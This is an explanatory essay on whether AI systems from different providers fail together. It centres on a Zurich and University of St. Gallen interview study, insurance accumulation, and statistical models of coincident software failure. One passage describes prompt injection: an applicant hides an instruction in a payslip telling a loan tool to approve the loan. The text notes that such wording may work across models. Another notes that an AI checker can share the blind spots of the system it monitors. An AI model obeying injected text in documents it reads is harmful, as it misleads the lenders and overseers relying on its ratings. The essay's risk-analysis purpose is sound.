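# Can separate AI providers fail together? The Zurich and St. Gallen report and the evidence on correlated AI failure

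## What it means for separate AI providers to fail together

AI systems from different providers can share weaknesses and fail in similar ways, according to *The AI resilience challenge – Keeping AI-related risk manageable*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026. A company that changes its AI provider, or buys from several, may therefore still face the same failures.

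Zurich, a Swiss insurer, uses AI itself and insures other companies against losses that AI causes. *How Do We Navigate a Safe AI Transformation*, an earlier Zurich paper, reports that the company had more than 460 generative AI applications in operation. The St. Gallen researchers based the new report on interviews with experts. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes it as a study of emerging vulnerabilities that does not measure how often they lead to losses.

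### The layers of an AI tool

Two imaginary firms, a bank and an online lender, each use an AI tool to screen loan applications. The tool reads the payslips and bank statements an applicant uploads, estimates how likely the applicant is to fall behind on the loan, and recommends approval or refusal. The two firms bought their tools from different providers. A provider is any company that supplies an AI model or an AI service to other organisations. The firms compete, they have never exchanged data, and their supplier lists have no name in common.

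The bank's staff see the application, which includes the screens, the rules on which documents to read, the written instructions that go to the model, and the score below which the tool recommends refusal. The model reads and rates the documents. It is a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusted over many examples until the outputs came close to the ones wanted. Many software companies pay for access to a foundation model, a large model that can serve many different tasks, instead of training their own. They send each document to it over the internet. In that case, the company that sold the loan tool is itself a customer of another provider, one the bank may never have heard of.

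That provider needs computers, and it often rents them from a cloud company, which runs data centres. Network services between the bank and the data centre route requests, check passwords and filter out hostile traffic. The remaining layer is training data, the examples the model learned from. For a foundation model, these are largely text from the web and from books; for a specialised credit model, they may be records of past loans and who repaid them. The model learns from this data before the tool goes on sale, so the data can't suffer an outage while the tool is in use, but correcting a flaw in it usually means training the model again.

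Some companies operate at more than one of these layers. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, draws attention to technology companies that sell both AI models and the infrastructure that models run on. A lender could stop using such a company's model and still rely on its data centres without knowing it. The Board also notes that new providers are offering open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two software companies could each download the same model, run it on their own machines and sell it under different brand names.

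### Four kinds of failure

A fault in one layer causes a different sort of trouble from a fault in another. For the two lenders, the possibilities look like this:

| Failure | What happens at the bank | Layers through which it can also reach the online lender |
|---|---|---|
| The service stops | The tool returns no ratings and applications pile up | Cloud and network, the model provider's own systems, a common application |
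| The output is wrong | The tool runs normally but rates bad risks as good ones | Training data, model, the rules in the application |
| An attacker compromises the system | An intruder copies applicants' files, alters ratings or shuts the tool down | Any layer |
| An agent takes a harmful action | The system pays out loans that no employee has approved | Model and training data for the misjudgement, application for the permissions |

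A stopped service is the easiest of these failures to notice. Staff know within minutes, and if the bank has prepared for it, they switch to a second system, which is called failover. Failover helps as long as the second system does not need the part that broke. If both systems run in the same data centre, an outage there stops both. Similar training data do not undermine failover, because a flaw in what a model has learned does not take it offline.

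Wrong output, unlike an outage, can go unnoticed for a long time, and switching providers may not fix it. Suppose both loan tools learned from records of a period of low interest rates, when borrowers on variable rates seldom missed a payment. Rates then rise, and both tools keep rating such borrowers as safe. Every server is running and no alarm sounds. The bank learns of the problem from missed payments a year or two later, and switching to the online lender's tool then would not help.

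An attack differs from an accident in its cause, but its effects can look much the same. Zurich's guidance on cyber risk uses the standard division into confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are lost when someone leaks data, tampers with them or makes the system unavailable. To the bank's staff, tampering may look like an ordinary run of bad ratings. But an attacker can choose to target the layer that the most customers depend on. Zurich's earlier paper makes this point about the whole supply chain, where one compromised model could affect thousands of applications. Attackers may not need a common supplier. An applicant could hide a line of text in a payslip that instructs the model to approve the loan, and because developers train many models to follow written instructions in much the same way, wording that works on one tool may work on the other.

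An agent is an AI system that acts without human approval at each step. Business Quarter contrasts a system that produces information for someone to review with one that has authority to start transactions or change business records. If the bank's tool were an agent, it would approve the loan, send the money and update the customer's file. It could make the same misjudgement about interest rates, but no employee would review the loan before the money was sent, so the mistake could be repeated hundreds of times before anyone looked. The two lenders might share the model's misjudgement, or they might share a default setting in the application that gives the agent a higher payment limit than either firm intended.

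Agents can also spread a failure from one firm to another. If the online lender sells some of its loans to the bank, and the bank's agent accepts the lender's ratings without checking them, one wrong rating causes losses at both firms. Zurich calls such chains cascading incidents and cites as a precedent the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and produced a 600-point market drop within minutes. A cascade needs a connection between the firms, unlike the two mechanisms at the centre of the November report.

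### Concentration risk and correlation risk

Concentration risk is the risk that one disruption hits many organisations at once because they depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure. The bank and the online lender face this risk if their tools send documents to the same foundation model, or use different models in the same cloud. Their supplier lists would not show either shared dependency, but a persistent buyer can discover it by asking each supplier who its own suppliers are.

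Correlation risk is the risk that separate AI systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design, decision logic or behaviour, even without a common provider or outage. For example, two lenders might use AI tools with different models, clouds and software companies, each trained only on its own firm's past loans. If both sets of loans date from the years of low interest rates, the tools can still misjudge the same borrowers. Questionnaires to suppliers would not reveal this, because no supplier has anything to disclose. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that such a connection may become apparent only when complaints, claims or legal disputes accumulate at different companies.

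Concentration usually leads to outages and correlation to bad decisions, but concentration can also cause bad decisions when a shared component keeps running with a fault. For example, if an update to a common foundation model makes it misread payslips, both lenders will refuse good applicants because they depend on the same model. The distinction between concentration and correlation depends on whether there is an identifiable common component. If there is, a firm can look for a provider that doesn't use it. Otherwise, the firm needs a second system that makes different mistakes, which it can't identify from contracts.

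The line between concentration and correlation is not always sharp, particularly for data. If both tools draw a live feed from one credit bureau, the bureau is a common supplier and its breakdown would be a case of concentration. The risk is correlation if the tools only learned from similar histories. A large collection of web text that several developers used in training falls somewhere between the two, though the November report's definition, as described in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), puts shared data under correlation.

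Zurich's use of the term "correlated failures" has changed. In the earlier paper, these failures arise when organisations deploy *identical* AI systems. *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* (2026), Zurich's short version from May, refers to "similar" systems. By November the term covers systems that look separate and have no provider in common. The claim that such systems fail together is much stronger. It hardly needs proof that two copies of one model make the same mistakes, but only tests and experience can settle whether models from competing companies do, and how often.

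The same problem can arise inside a single firm. A bank might use a second AI system to check the first one's ratings, but the second system will miss errors caused by blind spots the two share. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* calls this "monoculture collapse". It can happen even with different models if their developers used similar data, architectures and techniques. Adding more systems with the same blind spots would not catch those errors either.

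Financial regulators also distinguish the two risks, and know more about the first. The Financial Stability Board lists dependence on a few service providers as one vulnerability and "market correlations" as another, where AI leads financial firms to make similar decisions and so move markets together. Its early 2025 survey of members received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Many authorities asked the firms they supervise about AI from outside suppliers, but only a few collected any information on market correlations. Some assessed correlation together with provider concentration, which risks missing correlation between firms that share no provider.

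### Why insurers need losses to be independent

Failures are independent when knowing that one system has failed does not change the chance that another fails. In the loan example, suppose the online lender hears that the bank's tool has been too generous to borrowers on variable rates. If that gives the lender a good reason to check its own tool, the failures are not independent. Independence can also vary with the kind of failure. Two tools in separate data centres may have nearly independent outages but make mistakes on the same applicants.

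Insurance depends on pooling losses that are nearly independent. An insurer might collect a modest premium from each of a thousand lenders and pay the few that suffer a loss that year. It doesn't need to know in advance which lenders those will be. As long as the losses have unrelated causes, some lenders' bad luck is offset by others' good luck, and the total changes fairly little from year to year. The insurer can then set a premium that covers the expected claims, its costs and a margin for a worse year than usual.

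If all thousand lenders use tools with the same hidden flaw, nobody claims in most years and the business looks excellent. In the year the flaw comes to light, a large part of the pool claims at once, and too few lenders are left without claims for their premiums to cover the losses. Insuring another thousand lenders with the same flaw would only increase the total loss.

Insurers use the term accumulation for the build-up of many claims on one insurer from a single cause. They have long insured houses along the same coast, even though one storm can damage them all, so they don't need risks to be perfectly independent. They limit how many houses they cover in one place, cap what each policy pays, and keep capital in reserve. To do this, they need to know which customers a single event could hit. For storms, they can largely work this out from addresses. For concentration risk in AI, the equivalent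 would be a record of the models and clouds behind each customer's tools. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026), published ten days before the Zurich publication, reports the insurance broker's warning about this form of accumulation, which would come from failures at major technology providers. Insurers have no comparable record for correlation risk, and the customers who share it may be in different industries and countries.

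They may also claim under different policies. The bank might claim under a cyber policy for business lost during an outage, while the online lender might claim on its liability insurance if applicants it wrongly refused sue. If separate departments of the insurer handle these policies, each may see only a few unremarkable claims, and it could take some time before anyone connects them.

Reinsurers insure insurers. In return for part of the premium, a reinsurer takes over part of the losses, often everything between an agreed threshold and an upper limit. This pools risk on a larger scale. A reinsurer can bear a very bad storm season in Florida because it also collects premiums for risks such as earthquakes in Japan, which are unlikely to result from the storms. Spreading risk across regions would give less protection against a weakness shared by AI tools on every continent. Several insurers,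 each of which believed its own customers were well diversified, could claim from the same reinsurer in the same year. Zurich acknowledges in its earlier paper that private insurers and reinsurers may not be able to absorb the combined loss alone.

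## The interviews: what the Zurich and St. Gallen report found

The November report is based on 50 interviews that University of St. Gallen researchers conducted between July and September 2026, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. According to Business Quarter, the interviewees work in insurance, technology, cybersecurity, law and operational resilience (keeping a business running through a disruption).

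The interviews were qualitative. Such interviews can help explain risks by revealing mechanisms that a questionnaire might miss, but the number of people who mention a risk does not measure how often it occurs. According to Cueto, the university's researchers asked the questions, and a joint team from the university and the insurer then built a framework of four risk zones. Zurich therefore helped interpret opinions that came mostly from its own managers.

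### From similar systems to similar losses

Companies use several AI providers so that trouble at one does not stop all their work, and Business Quarter notes that this can protect them against some failures. But Cueto reports that systems from different providers can draw on similar data, assumptions, architecture or decision logic, which is the basis of the argument for correlation risk.

For the two loan tools, similar data could mean past loans from the same years of low interest rates. A similar assumption might be that applicants with a steady monthly salary are safer, which would count against a freelancer who earns more over the year. Architecture is the internal design of a model, and two models of the same design might both miss a figure on the ninth page of a long bank statement. Decision logic is how a tool gets from a rating to a recommendation. If both software companies used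 the cut-off in the same industry guideline, their tools could refuse the same borderline applicants even if the models had little else in common.

None of this causes trouble until cases arrive that the shared element handles badly, such as a wave of applications from freelancers. Since neither service has stopped, it may be impossible to tell when the problem began.

Each firm then deals with its own errors. The bank sees a borrower who has fallen behind, or an applicant who complains about a refusal, and handles the case as it did before it used AI. It can't see the online lender's files. If it suspects its tool, it also has a reason to keep quiet, since an admission could help applicants sue. The pattern may therefore appear only across firms, in complaints, claims, lawsuits and, Cueto adds, regulatory action.

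A single firm might never notice a flaw in the tool. Suppose a lender normally receives about 100 complaints a year from people who think it refused them unfairly. If complaints arrive independently of one another, chance alone will move the number up or down by about ten. If a flaw in the tool adds ten complaints, the lender receives 110. Chance would produce a number at least that high in about one year in six, so nobody investigates. But if the same flaw adds ten complaints at each of twenty lenders, the total is 2,200 instead of 2,000, and the probability of chance producing a total that high is below one in 100,000. Only someone who can add up all twenty figures is likely to see the pattern.

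An insurer is somewhere in between. If three of the twenty lenders were its customers and it somehow saw every complaint, it would count 330 where it expected 300. Chance would produce a count that high about one year in twenty, so it would be odd but hardly alarming. A regulator or ombudsman who hears from the customers of all twenty lenders is more likely to notice the excess.

Even the full total would not identify the cause. A newspaper series on unfair lending could raise complaints everywhere in the same year, even if no tool was flawed. The insurer Allianz Commercial finds that even for a single claim, it is often hard to prove whether AI caused the loss or made it worse, and by how much (Netzwoche, *KI beschäftigt Versicherer mit Forderungen in Millionenhöhe*, 2026). To establish a correlated failure, someone would have to prove that AI contributed to many claims at different companies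 and then show that the errors had a common cause.

The affected companies may be in different industries. A recruitment agency might use a tool that reads job applications and, like the loan tools, treats an irregular work history as a bad sign. The agency would face complaints from job seekers, and the lenders would face complaints from borrowers, in different courts and under different laws.

Most of these steps are easy to accept, since developers do use similar data and methods and firms do keep their complaints to themselves. The doubtful step is the claim that similar data and methods lead to similar mistakes. Competing developers also differ in many ways, such as in the private data they add, the instructions they write and the corrections they make after customers complain. Any of these differences might make two tools fail on different applicants. An expert can explain how a shared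 weakness would lead to shared errors, but the interviews did not measure how often it does.

The press accounts differ in how much they claim. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026), written for insurance professionals, states the conclusion in its title without qualification. Taken literally, this is a modest claim. If two tools make the same mistake slightly more often than chance would predict, their failures are not independent, yet the second tool would still catch most of the first one's errors. Netzwoche reports only that using several providers does not *automatically* protect a company against common risks. The University of St. Gallen's own announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), makes the broadest claim, that failures could spread across entire industries. This would require a large overlap between systems.

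### The four risk zones

The joint team's framework sorts AI risks into zones by how well people understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread. According to Netzwoche, understanding a risk includes being able to recognise it and to say who is responsible for it. The table gives the zones as Cueto describes them, each with an imaginary case from loan screening.

| Zone | Risks in it | A loan-screening case |
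|---|---|---|
| First | Limited, understandable losses that existing insurance products can in principle cover | The bank's tool misreads one employer's new payslips and refuses forty good applicants. Staff find the cause the same week. |
| Second | Risks with identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once | A cloud outage stops the tools of both lenders and of many other firms. |
| Third | Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability or decision pathways | The bank's tool refuses an applicant whose finances look sound. Nobody can reconstruct the reason, and the bank and its supplier blame each other. |
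| Fourth | Systemic risks whose scale and causes are very hard to determine in advance | Loan tools from many providers rate borrowers on variable rates too generously, and nobody has noticed. |

Concentration risk fits naturally in the second zone, at least when the common component is known. Correlation risk fits best in the fourth. But the same flaw can change zones as people's understanding of it changes. While the lenders are unaware that their tools misjudge borrowers on variable rates, the flaw is in the fourth zone. Once an analyst has traced the missed payments to training data from the years of low interest rates, the flaw has an identifiable cause and belongs in the second, even though the tools are just as faulty and as widespread as before.

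Which zone a risk belongs in also depends on who is assessing it. The bank knows its own tool, supplier and losses, so an occasional bad loan looks limited and understandable, which would put it in the first zone. To place it in the fourth, the bank would need to know that its competitors' tools have the same flaw. That requirement makes correlation risk hard to see, so the framework is easier to apply after a pattern has come to light than before.

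Another complication in the first dimension is that the cause of a failure can be clear when liability for it is not. The bank might establish exactly why its tool rated certain borrowers too generously and still face years of dispute over who should pay. The software company chose the model, another provider trained it, and the bank set the score below which the tool recommends refusal. An engineer might call that risk well understood when a lawyer would not. The short descriptions of the third zone combine uncertainty about cause with uncertainty about liability, although the first calls for better testing and the second for better contracts.

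Cueto reports that risks can move between zones as adoption, controls and recovery capabilities change. A flawed loan tool that could harm one lender can harm two hundred once two hundred use it, even if the software stays the same. Controls can have the opposite effect. If an employee must approve every loan above a certain amount, the tool's mistakes will cost less, and the employee's notes will make them easier to explain later. Recovery capabilities also matter, because an outage that would ruin a lender with no other way to process applications would only inconvenience one that can return to manual screening by the afternoon.

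Some of these changes are beyond any one company's control. The bank can add controls and prepare for outages, but it cannot decide how many other lenders buy similar tools. Its exposure could move from the third zone to the fourth during a year in which the bank changed nothing.

The zones have no numerical boundaries. Netzwoche says that the model classifies risks only conceptually and gives no failure probabilities. An insurer therefore could not use it to set a premium. Two careful risk managers could also put the same tool in different zones, and the framework would not settle which was right. It is still useful for organising a discussion, because it makes people consider how far a loss could spread, which they may neglect if they rate each AI tool separately.

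### The advice to companies

Zurich first recommends that companies map where they use AI and what those uses depend on, beyond their direct suppliers. Netzwoche says the map should cover the service providers, models and data sources behind each AI provider, and Business Quarter adds business processes. Including processes lets a company see where several tools feed into one activity. The bank might find that it uses separate AI tools to rate applicants, detect fraud and decide which borrowers to call about late payments, and that all three use the same income estimate.

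A map, like a supplier questionnaire, is better for finding shared components than shared mistakes. If it includes data sources, it might show that two tools were trained on the same public set of loan records. But no inventory will show that two teams of developers independently made the same assumption. To find that, the bank would have to give both tools the same difficult applications and compare the answers.

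The interviews also led to advice on accountability and on limiting what systems may do. A company should decide in advance who answers for each AI system, so that the credit department, the IT department and the supplier can't each assume that another is watching it. This addresses the unclear responsibility in the third zone. To limit the damage, the bank could let its tool approve small loans alone but require an employee to approve large ones, or stop automatic approvals for the day once they reach a set total.

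Unlike the other measures, limits work even when nobody knows what the flaw is. A daily ceiling on automatic approvals caps the loss whether the cause is a misjudgement about interest rates, a hidden instruction in a payslip or an error nobody has thought of. Limits therefore seem to be the most reliable part of the advice for correlated failures, which may go undetected for a long time. However, each loan an employee has to review reduces the time the tool saves.

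The report's remaining recommendations are that companies test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to an alternative during a disruption and keep critical activities running. Netzwoche, citing the university's announcement, lists running critical processes without AI among these tests.

These tests protect against different failures. An override stops a bad decision only if somebody recognises it as bad, and an employee who sees a hundred reasonable ratings a day may not question a bad one. Switching to a second AI system doesn't fix errors that both systems share, so the report's own argument weakens this part of its advice. A company should check that the second system makes different errors, as well as that it starts up when needed.

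Manual work avoids the weaknesses of models, but people have blind spots too. Loan officers who built their careers while rates were low might also trust borrowers on variable rates too much. They may also be out of practice if the tool has made most of the decisions for several years. Having staff process a day's applications without the tool would show how many they can handle, and comparing their decisions with the tool's would show where the two differ.

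In their public statements, both institutions stressed recovery as well as prevention. Mario Greco, Zurich's chief executive, said that a company should be aware of its dependence on AI and of the consequences of a failure, and should be ready to recover fast. Karolin Frankenberger, a professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the challenge is to build "systems we understand, can trust and can recover when they fail". This emphasis suits an outage, where recovery means restoring the service. Recovery from a correlated error is slower because a bank, for example, would also have to find the loans it wrongly made and the applicants it wrongly refused.

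Large companies may already see more of these dependencies. Cueto cites separate research by Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics, in which Fortune 100 companies reported 24% more causal links between their risks than in 2019, with AI adoption and supply chains driving the increase. The number of reported links could have risen because the companies' risks became more connected or because the companies became better at describing them.

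### Insurability as a warning sign

A risk is insurable if private insurers can cover it at a price that buyers will pay and insurers can bear. According to Cueto, the report treats insurability as a test of whether AI risks remain manageable. The idea is that insurers have money at stake, so a change in the terms they offer shows how they view a risk. *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026), an article on the Swiss financial news site finews.com, presents the study as explaining why insurers find such risks increasingly hard to price.

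The study lists four possible early signs of trouble. Premiums may rise. Insurers may lower coverage limits (the most a policy will pay) or add exclusions (clauses that remove a particular cause of loss from coverage). They may also demand more documentation, so the bank would have to show which version of the model it used, who approved it and how staff checked its ratings.

Each of these can have other causes. Premiums also rise when insurers have paid for a bad year of storms, or when fewer competitors are bidding. Stricter documentation may even be a good sign, because an insurer that learns more about its customers' AI tools can distinguish careful lenders from careless ones and may cover risks it would otherwise refuse. A single change in terms is therefore weak evidence. If several insurers cut limits and added exclusions for AI in the same year, while terms for other risks stayed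 the same, other causes would be much less likely. AI exclusions were not yet common in the summer of 2026. According to Cueto, Reuters reported in August that insurers such as QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI.

The signs may also come late for correlation risk in particular. Insurers learn a great deal from past claims, and they would have hardly any to learn from before a shared flaw came to light. Competition might even push premiums down in that time, and terms would tighten once the losses had arrived. To give an early warning, an insurer would have to charge more on suspicion, before it had suffered any losses, while competitors offered the same customers a lower price.

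An insurable risk is also not quite the same as a manageable one. The bank can manage the risk of a wrong rating through limits and human review even if no insurer will cover it. Conversely, an insurer might cover each of a thousand lenders because it has failed to see that they share a flaw, and the policies would then be easy to buy even though the risk was not under control.

The Zurich and St. Gallen report suggests that especially large systemic losses may require public-private solutions, in which government and insurers share the cost. It mentions natural catastrophe and terrorism schemes as general examples. It also holds that insurance cannot replace risk reduction or absorb every systemic loss. If the state promised to pay for any AI failure above a certain size, lenders would have less reason to pay for precautions against the largest failures, unless the scheme required them.

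### How much weight the interviews can bear

Interviews are good evidence that informed people consider a risk real and can explain how it would arise, but they don't reliably show how large it is. The study does not estimate how many of the bank's bad decisions a second provider would prevent. Business Quarter points out that the researchers do not claim AI will necessarily produce widespread simultaneous failures.

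It is difficult to treat agreement among the 50 interviewees as 50 separate pieces of evidence, because almost three quarters of them work for Zurich. Executives of one company attend the same briefings, read the same internal papers and learn from the same large claims. They could also already have read their employer's position. Zurich's earlier paper had described AI risk in three layers, and the company's treatment of correlated failures was public by May, two months before the interviews began. A Zurich executive who named correlation as a concern in August may have been drawing on experience or giving the company's existing view. The 14 outside specialists are a better check, but they are a small group to cover five fields.

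The university and the insurer were also partners before the study. On 29 October 2025, Zurich Insurance Group announced the Zurich AI Lab in *Zurich is reimagining the future of insurance with ambitious new AI Lab* (2025). The lab is a collaboration with the University of St. Gallen and the Agentic Systems Lab at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Doctoral and master's students lead the research, guided by professors and senior Zurich managers, and Greco is one of the executive sponsors, according to the financial technology site FF News. *PhD Researcher Zurich AI Lab (m/f/d)*, the University of St. Gallen's advertisement for a doctoral post, names Frankenberger as the supervisor.

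The lab's purpose is commercial as well as academic. Its partners want to speed up the development of AI products for insurance, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Zurich Insurance Group launches AI Lab together with the University of St.Gallen*. An account of the launch on sgba.ch quotes Greco calling the lab "our moonshot factory" and reports a commitment to fully safeguard the universities' scientific freedom. The university therefore had ties to the company whose executives it interviewed, though nothing here suggests that anyone adjusted the findings.

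It is hard to say whether Zurich's interests would lead it to overstate or understate the dangers of AI. An insurer may sell more cover if its customers worry about AI, and it would benefit if governments took over the largest losses. But Zurich also uses AI on a large scale and has told investors and customers that AI will transform its business, which gives it reasons to play the dangers down.

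Insurers are still worth asking. They read the contracts that divide responsibility between a bank and its suppliers, and they question customers about their controls before agreeing to cover them. They also learn about many losses that never appear in newspapers or court records, because companies often settle disputes privately and don't want to publicize their mistakes. According to Netzwoche, an Allianz Commercial analysis found that AI-related claims already reach into the millions, and the company expects a marked increase. The executives also know which department of an insurance company receives a claim and whether anyone compares it with similar claims elsewhere.

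Expert judgement is also a normal starting point for a new hazard. If a type of loss has rarely or never happened, there is no long record to analyse, and it would be unwise to wait for one before thinking about how such a loss could happen. Interviews can help later researchers decide what to measure, and they can be done within a few months, which matters when the models in use change so quickly.

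But the study makes only partial use of what insurers know. If insurers see hidden claims, that is a reason to publish data from those claims, but the study offers opinions. Even a small anonymised count would have helped. For example, Zurich might have reported how many AI-related claims it had received, how many were caused by wrong output and not an outage, and whether any two involved the same error in tools from different providers. One well-documented pair of that kind would have supported the correlation argument more than many further interviews. The global IT outage of 2024, which Cueto reports from the study as a precedent, is an example of concentration because it came from one company's faulty software update, and it had no direct connection with AI.

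Outsiders cannot see Zurich's claims files, but they can test the doubtful step in its argument. Anyone with access to two models from competing providers can give them the same questions and count how many both get wrong.

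## Theory: how shared weaknesses undo diversification

The harm from a shared mistake depends on who bears it. An insurer with a thousand clients worries about many losses in the same year, while a firm with two AI providers worries about losing both at once. To calculate their risk, both need to know the chance of a single failure and the correlation between failures.

### A pool of a thousand clients

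Suppose an insurer covers n clients, each with probability p of an AI-related loss in a given year. A client's result is 1 if it has a loss that year and 0 if it doesn't. The correlation between two clients' results, r, is 0 if their losses are independent and 1 if they always have losses in the same years. For simplicity, assume r is the same for every pair.

The insurer needs to know how much the share of clients with a loss varies from year to year. The usual measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives a typical distance. One client's record has a variance of p(1 − p). Two clients also have a covariance, which measures how far their records move together and equals r × p(1 − p). The variance of the total number of losses is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, because each client pairs with n −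 1 others. Dividing by n² turns the total into a share:

Variance of the share = p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The term (1 − r)/n shrinks as the insurer adds clients, but the term r stays the same however large the pool becomes.

With 1,000 clients and p = 2%, the insurer expects 20 losses a year. If r = 0, the standard deviation is about 4 clients, so a year with 35 losses would be very rare. If r = 0.05, the standard deviation is about 32, and the 1,000 clients spread risk only about as well as 20 independent clients would. Adding 9,000 more clients would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent clients can never exceed 1/r, which is 20.

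Even a correlation of 0.05 means that if one client has a loss, the chance that any other client has one in the same year rises from 2% to about 7%.

The number of losses can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 32 around a mean of 20 implies many years below the average and a few far above it. For example, in nineteen years out of twenty about 13 clients might have a loss, and in the other year, when a shared flaw comes to light, about 156 might. If each loss costs 1 million francs and the insurer collects 20 million a year to pay for them, it has about 7 million left over in most years and is about 136 million short in the bad one.

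### A firm with two providers

If a firm uses two providers that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail at once is p² + r × p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between their failures. When p is 2%, this chance is 0.04% if the failures are independent and about 0.63% if r = 0.3, nearly sixteen times as much.

Even so, the second provider cuts the time the firm is without a working system by more than two thirds, from 2% with one provider. If the two failed independently, the cut would be 98%. The calculation also assumes that the firm notices each failure and switches successfully. That is plausible for an outage, but if two loan tools disagree about an applicant, the bank still has to work out which one is wrong.

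The same correlation can matter far more to an insurer than to the firm:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation in a pool of 1,000 clients | Equivalent number of independent clients | Time both providers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 clients | 1,000 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 15 clients | 91 | 0.06% |
| 0.05 | 32 clients | 20 | 0.14% |
| 0.10 | 44 clients | 10 | 0.24% |
| 0.30 | 77 clients | 3 | 0.63% |

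At r = 0.05, the second provider still covers 93% of the first one's failures, so the firm could reasonably treat the two as nearly independent. But even this small correlation removes most of the benefit of a large pool, so the firm's insurer could not reasonably do the same.

### Why separately built systems fail together

These formulas take r as given. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA technical memorandum, explains why r should be above zero even when the builders have no contact with each other. Engineers had long protected critical computers by duplicating the hardware, since two parts seldom wear out at the same time. Some hoped to protect software similarly by having separate teams write programs to one specification and using a vote among the programs' outputs. But software fails on inputs that its programmers handled wrongly,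 rather than from wear, and different programmers may find the same inputs difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee imagine a large population of programs that teams might write for a task. The difficulty of an input is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. If two teams work separately, their programs are two random draws from the population, and the chance that both fail on a particular input is its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

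P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the result if failures are independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. So even if the teams work independently, their programs' failures may not be independent. A low failure rate does not make failures independent either, because independence depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs.

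Suppose 90% of loan applications are easy, and a randomly chosen tool fails on 0.1% of them. The other 10%, perhaps from people with irregular incomes, are hard, and a tool fails on 20% of those. A single tool then fails on 2.09% of all applications. If failures were independent, two tools would both fail on 0.044%. The actual figure is 0.40%, about nine times as high.

This is because about 96% of a tool's failures occur on hard applications. If one tool has failed, the application is almost certainly hard, so the other tool has about a 19% chance of failing too. The correlation between their failures is about 0.17, even though neither builder copied from the other.

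In one example, Eckhardt and Lee assume programs that each fail on average on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough for a majority vote to be wrong less than once in a billion inputs, but with the variation in difficulty they assume across inputs, it takes seventeen. On inputs where more than half of the population of programs fail, adding programs to the vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

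The model applies fairly naturally to AI tools from different providers, but it may underestimate how often they fail together. It assumes that the teams work separately, whereas AI developers often train on the same public text. Two tools could then learn the same error, and their failures would be correlated even among applications of equal difficulty.

The same reasoning applies when a second AI system checks the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) replaces the single difficulty of a case with two chances, that the first system makes an error and that the checker misses it. If both chances are high for the same cases, more errors get through than the average rates suggest. To test the checker's independence, Ghanem proposes comparing how often it misses the first system's errors with how often it misses errors from an unrelated source. If it misses 30% of the first system's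 errors and 10% of the unrelated ones, the first system's errors get through three times as often as they would if the checker were independent.

### Choosing systems that fail on different inputs

Eckhardt and Lee's result depends on every team drawing from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use deliberately different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance:

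P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two systems then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose one loan tool fails more often on irregular incomes and the other on long bank statements, and each problem affects a different 10% of applications. With the same failure rates as before, both tools fail on only about 0.004% of applications, roughly a tenth of the independent rate. But if half of each tool's hard applications are also hard for the other, the joint rate rises to 0.20%, more than four times the independent rate.

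Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review both models in *Modelling software design diversity* and see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They expect different methods to share some difficulties, so the covariance would be positive but smaller than if both teams used the same method. Deliberately using different methods should therefore help on average, provided the methods are about equally reliable.

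That condition matters when a firm chooses a backup. A very different system may be so unreliable that it fails on many of the first system's hard cases anyway. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that two mediocre systems with different weaknesses can make a better pair than the two best systems. Ranking AI models by accuracy would not reveal this, because it scores each model alone.

Variety is also less certain to help when systems vote. If two of three must be right, a mixed group can do worse than three systems built by one method, and even worse than a single system. This can happen if many inputs cause exactly two of the three to fail.

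### Why one correlation can hide the worst case

With more than two systems, even accurate pairwise correlations don't show how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models each fail on 20 of 1,000 tasks, and any two have six failures in common. All three fail together on six tasks if every pair shares the same six failures, but on none if each pair shares a different six, even though the failure rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

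Pairwise correlations alone don't determine the all-wrong rate, which is the share of tasks on which every model in a group fails. To estimate it from them, a researcher has to assume how failures are related across the whole group. A common choice is the single-factor Gaussian copula, which *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) applies to language model errors.

In this setup, every model receives a hidden score on each task and fails if the score is below a cut-off. Part of the score is common to all the models, and the rest is random and independent for each model. Both parts follow a bell curve. The cut-off determines how often a model fails, and the weight of the common part determines how strongly the models' failures are correlated, so researchers can adjust the two separately.

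The copula's drawback is that each model always has some luck of its own. A very low common score makes every model likely to fail, but in a large enough group at least one will usually succeed by chance. The copula therefore gives little probability to a task that every model fails, such as one that depends on a fact missing from all their training data.

Suppose ten providers each fail on 2% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 between the failures of any two. Under the Gaussian copula, all ten fail together on about 0.06% of tasks. Suppose instead that all ten fail on the same 0.6% of tasks, and that each fails independently on 1.4% of the rest. The failure rate is still 2% and the correlation is still 0.3, but all ten fail together about ten times as often.

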